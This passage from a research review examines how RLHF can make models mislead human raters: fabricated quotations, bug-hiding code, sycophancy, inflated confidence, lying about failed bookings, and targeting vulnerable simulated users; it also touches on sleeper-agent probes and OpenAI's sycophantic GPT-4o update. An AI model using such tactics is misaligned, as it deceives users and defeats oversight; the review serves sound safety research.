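A similar calculation for programming, with about 35% of programs correct, gives a drop in d' from about 0.9 to 0.3. This estimate is rougher than the one for reading because it depends more on the exact share of correct programs.

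These estimates point to a loss of discrimination, not just a uniform rise in confidence that an overseer could correct for.

### What the confidence ratings show

Wen and colleagues also looked at how confident raters were about incorrect outputs, but call these results preliminary. On the reading task, raters accepted more incorrect answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, most of the increase was at 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

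The reading result is direct evidence that raters made more confident errors on incorrect outputs. An overseer who trusted every answer a rater accepted with full confidence would have let more of these errors through. But the overseer would also want to know what share of all fully confident verdicts were wrong. That share depends on the ratings of correct outputs, and the researchers don't report how those ratings were distributed.

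The way the researchers paid raters is another reason for caution. Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by reporting exactly how confident they are. The programming payments did not work like this:

| Rating | Payment if the verdict was right | Payment if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A programmer who was 75% sure could expect $3.50 for saying so and $7 for claiming to be certain. Claiming certainty gave the highest expected pay to anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right, which even a guesser has. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" ratings, and they warn against reading the confidence labels as true probabilities. The programmers still chose 75% often, which suggests they weren't simply maximizing their pay. Readers earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50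 for an incorrect one, whatever their confidence, so they had no financial reason either to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully.

The study does not show whether metacognitive efficiency changed. Wen and colleagues did not calculate meta-d', which requires confidence ratings for correct and incorrect outputs. Even with the full data, efficiency would be hard to interpret, because the ratio of meta-d' to d' becomes unstable when d' is close to zero and makes little sense when d' is negative.

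Metacognitive sensitivity probably fell, simply because discrimination fell. An ideal observer with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would have a type 2 AUROC of about 0.58 at a d' of 0.47, and about 0.52 at a d' of 0.11. So after training on the general reward, an overseer could have learned almost nothing about which verdicts to keep from the confidence of even raters with perfect insight into their own judgement.

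### How the outputs misled raters

Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the raters' written reasons. Both reading policies made up evidence, but the trained policy did so more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and both policies wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting policy supported this with a paragraph of general reasoning, while the trained policy gave what looked like long quotations from the passage, with named researchers, dates and sums such as $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. A rater agreed with the trained policy because of the "statement and statistics".

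The trained policy also contradicted itself less. In one case, the starting policy began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, and raters noticed. Participants in Si and colleagues' study also caught many of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations by spotting contradictions. Training on plausibility seems to have removed some of these warning signs while leaving the answers just as wrong.

In programming, the trained policy's incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the starting policy's usually failed the first. The trained policy's programs also had fewer helper functions (short, named blocks of code that each do one job) and more complicated logic. For one problem, the starting policy put its logic in a short function called "check", where raters easily found the mistake. The trained policy's program had nested loops and no such function,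 so raters resorted to testing it, and it passed every test they wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3%.

That example was selected, and in another the trained policy's program was the better of the two, though still wrong. But the researchers also measured helper functions and complexity across the incorrect programs and found the same difference.

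The two tasks match the cue model's two ways of raising confidence. On the reading task, the policy mostly improved how its arguments looked to someone without time to check them. On the programming task, raters checked the code by running tests, but the policy had learned to produce errors that such tests would miss.

### Training on true correctness

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with true correctness as the reward. The reading policy was rewarded only for the right answer, and the programming policy only when its program passed every test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased in both tasks, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

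The programming control is more informative than the reading one. After the model was trained on correctness, programmers became more confident and better calibrated, so the training algorithm alone doesn't explain the damage. (Training only for correctness can still make solutions harder to judge, as it did in another experiment.) In the reading control, the reward didn't depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, weak arguments would have kept the false positive rate low whatever else the training did.

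Wen and colleagues also tried to find the errors without raters, using a probe, which is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger. Their probe did little better than chance on the RLHF policy. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned when to write bad code, whereas a policy that can't solve a problem may contain no internal sign that its program is wrong.

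### A reward model without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2025) had planned to build on the experiment. When they repeated the training for the reading task, each of their policies gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published answered B 88.5% of the time, which its developers hadn't known. These results led Chandna and colleagues to examine the code.

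They found that neither reward model was given the passage, only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't check an answer, so it mostly rewards arguments that sound right.

One version of Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the omission was deliberate for the task-specific reward. They argue that raters with little time can't check every answer against a long document, and that earlier studies of oversight also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a debate between two sides and a tool that checked whether quotations were real.

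The reply makes a fair point about time pressure, but the raters had the passage for three minutes, while the general reward model used in their place didn't have it. The reply also doesn't explain why the model lacked the passage.

Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions the omission. This is slightly too strong, because a table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so few readers could have worked out the real setup from the table.

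### A policy that saw only the opening

The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, because the code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Llama 2 can accept 4,096 tokens, so the policy could have received much more, though not always the whole passage.

To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86 to 88% of questions. A policy that knew the answer to the other 12 to 14% and guessed the rest would be right about 56 or 57% of the time. The trained model started at about 52%, so it could gain only about 4 or 5 points in accuracy, though it had much more room to become more persuasive.

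That ceiling is only approximate, because GPT-4o judged whether the shortened passage settled the question unambiguously, and even an incomplete passage can make one answer more likely. The control experiment probably used the same shortened passages. If so, rewarding true correctness was enough to raise accuracy despite the missing text, and the reward model's missing passage may have done more harm than the policy's.

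Wen and colleagues reply that several popular training frameworks shorten inputs this way. They accept that leading AI companies can afford to train on long texts, but think many other companies can't. Still, a developer with a small budget could choose shorter passages instead of asking questions about missing text. Developers may often shorten inputs, but they probably seldom cut so much that most of the questions become unanswerable.

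### Was the misleading behaviour unintended?

Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of behaviour that arises from "standard, innocuous practices", unlike earlier work in which researchers had deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues argue that the flaws in the training make the experiment more like that earlier work.

In their reply, the researchers describe the study as a model organism, meaning a model built to show a problem so that researchers can examine it. On this view, flawed rewards were part of the design, but deception was not. The researchers never told the policy to mislead people or rewarded it for doing so. They say that intentionality is "a spectrum" but stand by the claim that the deception was unintended.

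Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "intended". Nobody asked the policy to mislead raters, and the reward model and the raters were different enough that success with one didn't guarantee success with the other. But the training left persuasion as almost the only way for the reading policy to earn more reward. Whether the researchers meant to close off the alternative matters little to someone who wants to know how often ordinary training leads to this result. A commenter on Chandna and colleagues' post notes that other papers have cited the study as a natural example of misalignment, so some readers have taken it as evidence about ordinary training.

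### The partial replication

Chandna and colleagues retrained the reading policy with the general reward. With roughly the original setup, they got the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then made several changes at once:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters and room for much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
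- The policy had to reason before it answered, instead of answering first and then defending the answer.
- New instructions told the reward model to focus on evidence and to distrust any quotation that did not match the passage word for word.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. The policy also stopped giving the same letter every time.

To isolate the effect of the passages, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the full text. But accuracy no longer fell while the score rose, as it had originally.

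The second result suggests that the original pattern is fragile, since it disappeared with a newer model and different instructions even when the reward model couldn't see the passage. It also contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the pattern. If that were true, hiding the passage again should have brought the pattern back. They didn't test the new model and the new instructions separately. The warning about false quotations could partly explain the change, because it targets one of the trained policy's main tactics.

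Their test is also narrower than the question of whether raters can still trust their own confidence, because it counts only policies that become less accurate as their scores rise. A policy whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more convincing would not count, although it could mislead raters just as badly. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and most of the harm came from changes in how raters judged the incorrect answers.

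Even the policy with full passages was wrong 28% of the time, and the replication did not measure how convincing those answers were. If the false positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original, raters would have accepted incorrect answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24% before training, because the policy gave fewer incorrect answers. The policy would have been better overall, but a rater who saw an incorrect answer would have been more likely to believe it than before training.

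Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the replication has no data on raters' approval, accuracy or confidence. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, but they expect the same problems there because that reward model also lacked the passage. Each run with full passages took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they cite their limited university budget as one reason for not doing more.

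Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming policy either, but they found similar flaws in its setup. Around a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit and lost their endings. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that raters struggled with. These flaws are milder than those in the reading task, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

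### How far the result applies to ordinary RLHF

The critique doesn't undermine the finding that these outputs misled these raters, because flaws in the training don't change how the raters responded. The people in the reading task had the full passage, knew the answer might be wrong, and earned more for judging it correctly, but still accepted many more incorrect answers from the trained policy. The tactics that the policy learned from an automatic reward also worked on people who had played no part in the training. This wasn't guaranteed, because a reward model and a person may have different weaknesses.

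The broader claim, that standard RLHF makes models misleading, has much weaker support. In the original reading task, the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so persuasive arguments could reliably earn higher scores but correct answers couldn't. When Chandna and colleagues made the correct answer available to both the policy and the reward model, accuracy improved substantially. Both results fit the theory of Shapira and colleagues, but too many things changed between the two experiments for the comparison to test it cleanly.

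On this reading, the original result should apply best to tasks where the policy often can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect it. Better engineering can fix that for questions about a story, but not for a research problem that neither the policy nor its raters can solve. Such problems also depend most on raters, and the size of the effect on them is unknown. Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the flaws inflated the reported effects.

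The programming result is less affected by the critique. Its main weakness, public from the start, is that the reward was a pass on two easy tests, so the policy would naturally learn to pass easy tests. A developer with a fuller set of tests would use it, and the control shows that training on fuller tests can leave raters better calibrated. The result is more relevant to work where the available checks are no more thorough than the raters' own.

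## Other experiments with models trained to convince

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) deliberately rewarded a model for being wrong, which Wen and colleagues never did. This was part of a method for making solutions easier to check. They trained one model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover had to convince the verifier of correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, of incorrect ones. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easy for a person to check.

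### Convincing and right, or convincing and wrong

The verifier gives each solution a score for how likely it is to be correct. Let $V'$ be that score minus the average for all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

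The last line puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. A helpful prover loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average, but only 0.5 for an incorrect one that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put fitting the role first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

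Training ran in rounds:

1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, choosing the role at random for each problem.
3. They stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new prover's solutions then join the next verifier's training data.

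Both models start afresh each round, so only the collection of solutions changes. As the collection grew, the prover needed more training to find errors that fooled the verifier, and the errors became subtler. One early sneaky solution added 45 and 90 minutes to get 110, then converted three hours to 150 minutes. A later one, about the cost of painting some rooms, had only one error. It divided the total area of 1,150 square feet by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it based its answer on four gallons instead of three.

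In the main human study, 75 raters had 45 seconds, and no calculator or scratch paper, to decide whether each solution was correct. They gave about 16,000 verdicts. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Half the solutions were correct, so a rater who accepted everything would have scored 50%. The gain therefore came from raters getting better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, rather than simply accepting more of them.

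By the end of training, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This implies that the early rounds made its solutions harder to judge than the original model's, and that later rounds reversed this.

Raters were fairly accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions too, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. If those solutions were all incorrect, as the role required, the false positive rate rose. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Ten raters had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused all of the decline, or practice could have hidden part of it.

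The study by Kirchner and colleagues did not collect confidence ratings. Raters clicked "True" or "False" and were told to make their best guess if time ran out, so their verdicts don't show whether they were sure or guessing. The only indirect evidence of confidence is response time, since Koriat found that people are more confident in answers they give quickly. Raters needed less time to judge the helpful prover's solutions correctly in later rounds, which suggests that they also became more confident when they were right. But the study reports times only for correct verdicts. If wrong verdicts also became faster, confidence may have been no better a guide to accuracy than before.

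In another version of the training, closer to ordinary RLHF, the prover was assigned no role and its reward was the verifier's score. Against weak verifiers, the prover learned to score well with solutions that were mostly wrong, and the researchers ended each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. Raters in the flawed pilot judged solutions from three rounds of this training about equally well, so there is no good evidence that the training made solutions easier or harder for people to judge.

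### Correct answers that people cannot check

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only on whether its final answer was correct. It became the most accurate of their provers, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, much of the text was unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Raters judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than the original model's, especially on problems the prover often got wrong.

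The choice of problems could explain part of the drop. The researchers excluded problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so a more accurate prover may have been tested on harder problems. But the helpful prover also became more accurate, and its solutions became easier to judge, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Raters can get worse at judging a model's outputs even if its training doesn't reward persuasion. When outputs are graded with an answer key, only the final number counts, not the text that people need to read. If that text becomes harder to follow during training, only a small penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts the change.

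This seems to conflict with the programming control of Wen and colleagues, in which raters were more confident and better calibrated after the model was trained on correctness. But in that control, the reward depended on the whole program, which the raters also judged and had ten minutes to run. In the maths experiment, the reward depended on one number at the end of a solution, and raters had 45 seconds to read the rest. The reading control is closer to the maths experiment because it also rewarded only the answer, but its raters could choose "unsure" and the maths raters couldn't.

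An unintelligible solution may be less dangerous to an overseer than a persuasive error. A rater who can't follow a solution probably knows it, and their low confidence would then show that the verdict should be discarded. Raters would be less accurate overall, but their confidence might still track their accuracy, or even track it better. This can't be tested with Kirchner and colleagues' data.

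The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They think it may be avoidable if one model finds the answer and another rewrites the solution for people.

### One-sided arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did record people's confidence. Like Wen and colleagues, they used questions about long passages, but their judges never saw the passages. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. The researchers made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge.

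More persuasive consultants made language model judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Human confidence was also better calibrated with debate. At every confidence cutoff, the remaining verdicts were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

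These results suggest that confidence is a less reliable guide to accuracy when raters hear only one side, as they do when they read an ordinary model answer. But the comparison is between debate and consultancy, so it doesn't show how human confidence changes as a consultant becomes more persuasive. A tool also marked which quotations came from the passage, so the models couldn't pass off invented evidence as verified.

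A small experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It had 25 participants per condition and used an AI that was right half the time. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was much higher when participants saw an explanation in favour of the answer than in the other conditions, and lowest when they saw the case for and against.

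### Training for political persuasion

In politics, researchers have selected models' replies for persuasiveness and then checked their accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, before and after the conversation. A fact-checking model then rated the accuracy of about 467,000 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

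The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This method did not change the model that wrote the replies.

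| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama 405B told to fabricate information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike and left less to choose from. The third row of the table compares two versions of a commercial model, but OpenAI had not published how their training differed, so this row can't show that training on approval caused the change.

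The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect. Models changed more minds when they made more factual claims, and the most persuasive models were less accurate when they were told to provide lots of information. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones. Among models with the same simple conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

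Selecting for persuasion could therefore favour making many claims without specifically favouring false ones. The number of claims would then act like a surface cue in the cue model.

Some of the same researchers later tested AI models against elite debaters, who had prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The models shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models lost this advantage when the researchers limited them to human typing speeds and message lengths, which also cut their factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

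The researchers instructed these models to persuade but did not train them to, so the study is evidence about what models can do rather than about the effects of training. Its most relevant finding is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

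That correlation is evidence of poor discrimination, though people rated a whole conversation, not individual claims. Neither study measured output confidence or verdict confidence. Agreement with a policy differs from confidence that a statement is correct, and policy questions often have no correct answer. The effects also faded. Among the people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the average shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a rater's verdict enters the training data within minutes, so even a short-lived effect on raters could influence the model being trained.

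### Feedback before and after the outcome

Raters often have to predict whether an answer will turn out to be useful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such predictions rewards a model for making people too optimistic, and they tested a remedy, which is to ask for the rating after the rater has seen the outcome. Let $s$ be the true situation, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $z$ the user's state of mind after talking to the model. The two kinds of feedback estimate different values:

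$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s, z)\big]$$

$U$ is the expected benefit to the user, which depends on $z$ in both cases because the conversation affects what the user buys. For immediate feedback, the user averages over their own beliefs $b$, which the model can distort. For hindsight feedback, the average is over $P$, a prediction of the situation made independently of what the model told the user. The immediate value is close to the apparent value in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that what the rater can't see is in the future.

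Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to simulate both the customers and the outcomes, to avoid exposing people to bad purchases. In one series of simulations, training the shop assistant on immediate feedback made customers steadily more satisfied, while the true benefit fell below zero. For example, the trained assistant claimed that products met a requirement for 8K resolution when none did.

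The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people, with 100 talking to each. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement, and they rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. They could then return the product. True benefit was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

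| | Model trained on immediate feedback | Model trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate satisfaction would have thought the models were equally good. Immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with true benefit for the model trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

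This is close to the relation between confidence and accuracy, with satisfaction in place of confidence. A customer who expects a purchase to work out should be satisfied, but satisfaction also depends on things like politeness. The study didn't test people with the model from before training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between the groups came from immediate feedback weakening the relation and how much from hindsight strengthening it. A significant correlation in one group but not the other also doesn't prove that the two correlations differ.

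Hindsight can help only when someone can find out or realistically simulate what happened. That is easy for the resolution of a television and much harder for a research claim that nobody can check. According to Liang and colleagues, even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because the model's answer can't influence the simulated facts. That is true if the simulator never sees the answer, but errors in the simulation would still make some ratings wrong.

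### How flattery and confident wording earn reward

A policy can pick up raters' tendencies through the reward model, even if no rater sees the policy's later outputs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such tendencies in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. Raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

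"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model preferred a response that agreed with the misconception to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no details, while the agreeing responses were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing response 45% of the time.

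Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing responses with the explained corrections also usually preferred the truth, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery alone can't explain their errors. They also had no internet access, and some of them probably found the false argument more convincing. The researchers recorded each person's preference but not their confidence, so the errors could have been hesitant guesses or confident mistakes.

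Optimizing against the same reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during this stage of Claude 2's training, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model reduced two forms. Sharma and colleagues also told a model to be sycophantic, then used the reward model to pick from 4,096 of its responses to the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truthfulness had chosen. The reward model favored truthful responses, but too weakly to select one in most cases where one was available.

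*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It re-examined three preference datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Human raters therefore seem to prefer flattery only in particular situations.

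Sycophancy can also affect people's confidence directly. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from an AI. Sycophantic feedback made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guess. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with an AI instructed to confirm their idea and by 5.4 points with an ordinary GPT model, but fell by 15.8 points with an AI instructed to challenge it. The paper concludes that the ordinary model raised confidence about as much as the sycophantic one. The evidence for this is weak because the test counted any difference below 11.3 points as equivalent, a margin larger than either increase. The study also measured confidence in participants' own guesses rather than in an AI's output.

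Confident wording can earn reward, much as agreement can. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of a response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response. Models also gave their own answers higher confidence scores after RLHF than before. In the researchers' own training runs, standard RLHF generally made answers more accurate, but made stated confidence less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

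All of these scores are the model's stated confidence, not output confidence or verdict confidence, because no rater was involved. But Steyvers and colleagues found that people judge an answer more likely to be correct when its wording is more certain. If a policy learns to sound certain because the reward model scores certain-sounding answers higher, raters will probably become more confident too. No one has tested this whole sequence in one experiment. A number at the end of an answer may also affect people less than a confident tone throughout.

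Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on responses that people chose and low stated confidence on those they rejected. The other changes the reward during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of these scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence and loses 0.8 for stating 10%. For a response that scores 1 below average, the signs are reversed. Both corrections improved calibration without a general loss of accuracy. In one test on maths problems, retraining the reward model lowered calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard RLHF.

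Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct. This makes both easier to apply but also limits them, because they match stated confidence to the preferences of people or a reward model. If those preferences favour a persuasive wrong answer, both methods will reward the policy for sounding certain about it.

### Who recorded confidence

Of the studies in this table, only the one by Wen and colleagues compares raters' confidence in a model's outputs before and after training.

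| Study | Optimized against | What people did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Reward models, or two easy tests | Judged answers and programs | Output confidence, before and after training |
| Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 | A small verifier, an answer key, or both | Judged maths solutions | Not recorded |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | A model predicting what would persuade a judge | Chose between two answers | Recorded, for debate and consultancy |
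| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A reward model predicting changes of mind | Rated agreement with political statements | Not recorded |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No one (instructed to persuade) | Rated agreement, or donated | Not recorded |
| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated customers | Shopped and rated the service | Satisfaction only |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | A reward model | Chose between a false and a true response | Not recorded |
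| Leng and colleagues, 2024 | Reward models | No human participants | The model's stated confidence |
| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 2026 | No one (ordinary or instructed model) | Tried to discover a rule | Confidence in their own guess |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026 | No one (different kinds of explanation) | Judged AI answers | Main measures use verdicts only |

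## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies with released models collect far more approval ratings than any experiment does. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and any of them could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But these ratings don't record whether the answer was correct or how sure the user was, so most evidence from deployment covers only approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

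On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the model became sycophantic because the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that feedback entered the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

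A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose flattery costs an answer 1 point on the primary signal and gains it 2 points on user feedback. If feedback has a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points, but at a weight of 0.6 it raises the total by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

It is unclear how much of the damage came from user feedback. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the user feedback signal.

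OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests, which cover maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence of quality because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of approval. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It now says this was the wrong decision.

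By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped reveal the problem and probably also helped cause it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user metrics look good.

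The episode shows that a model can pass a test of approval and still be worse for its users. It doesn't show that the model's factual answers became less accurate, and OpenAI's accounts include no figures on users' confidence. Unlike paid raters, the users who gave feedback were often judging replies to their own beliefs and plans.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training on user feedback could go wrong. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The same model also simulated the users, except in one setting where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the users' ratings. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model and rated its replies. The researchers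 then trained it on conversations rated especially high or low, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from ratings of single answers without comparing pairs.

One of the four settings had a clear factual answer. A user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This closely matches Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides a failed installation.

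In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about things like drug use or theft. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise gameable users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

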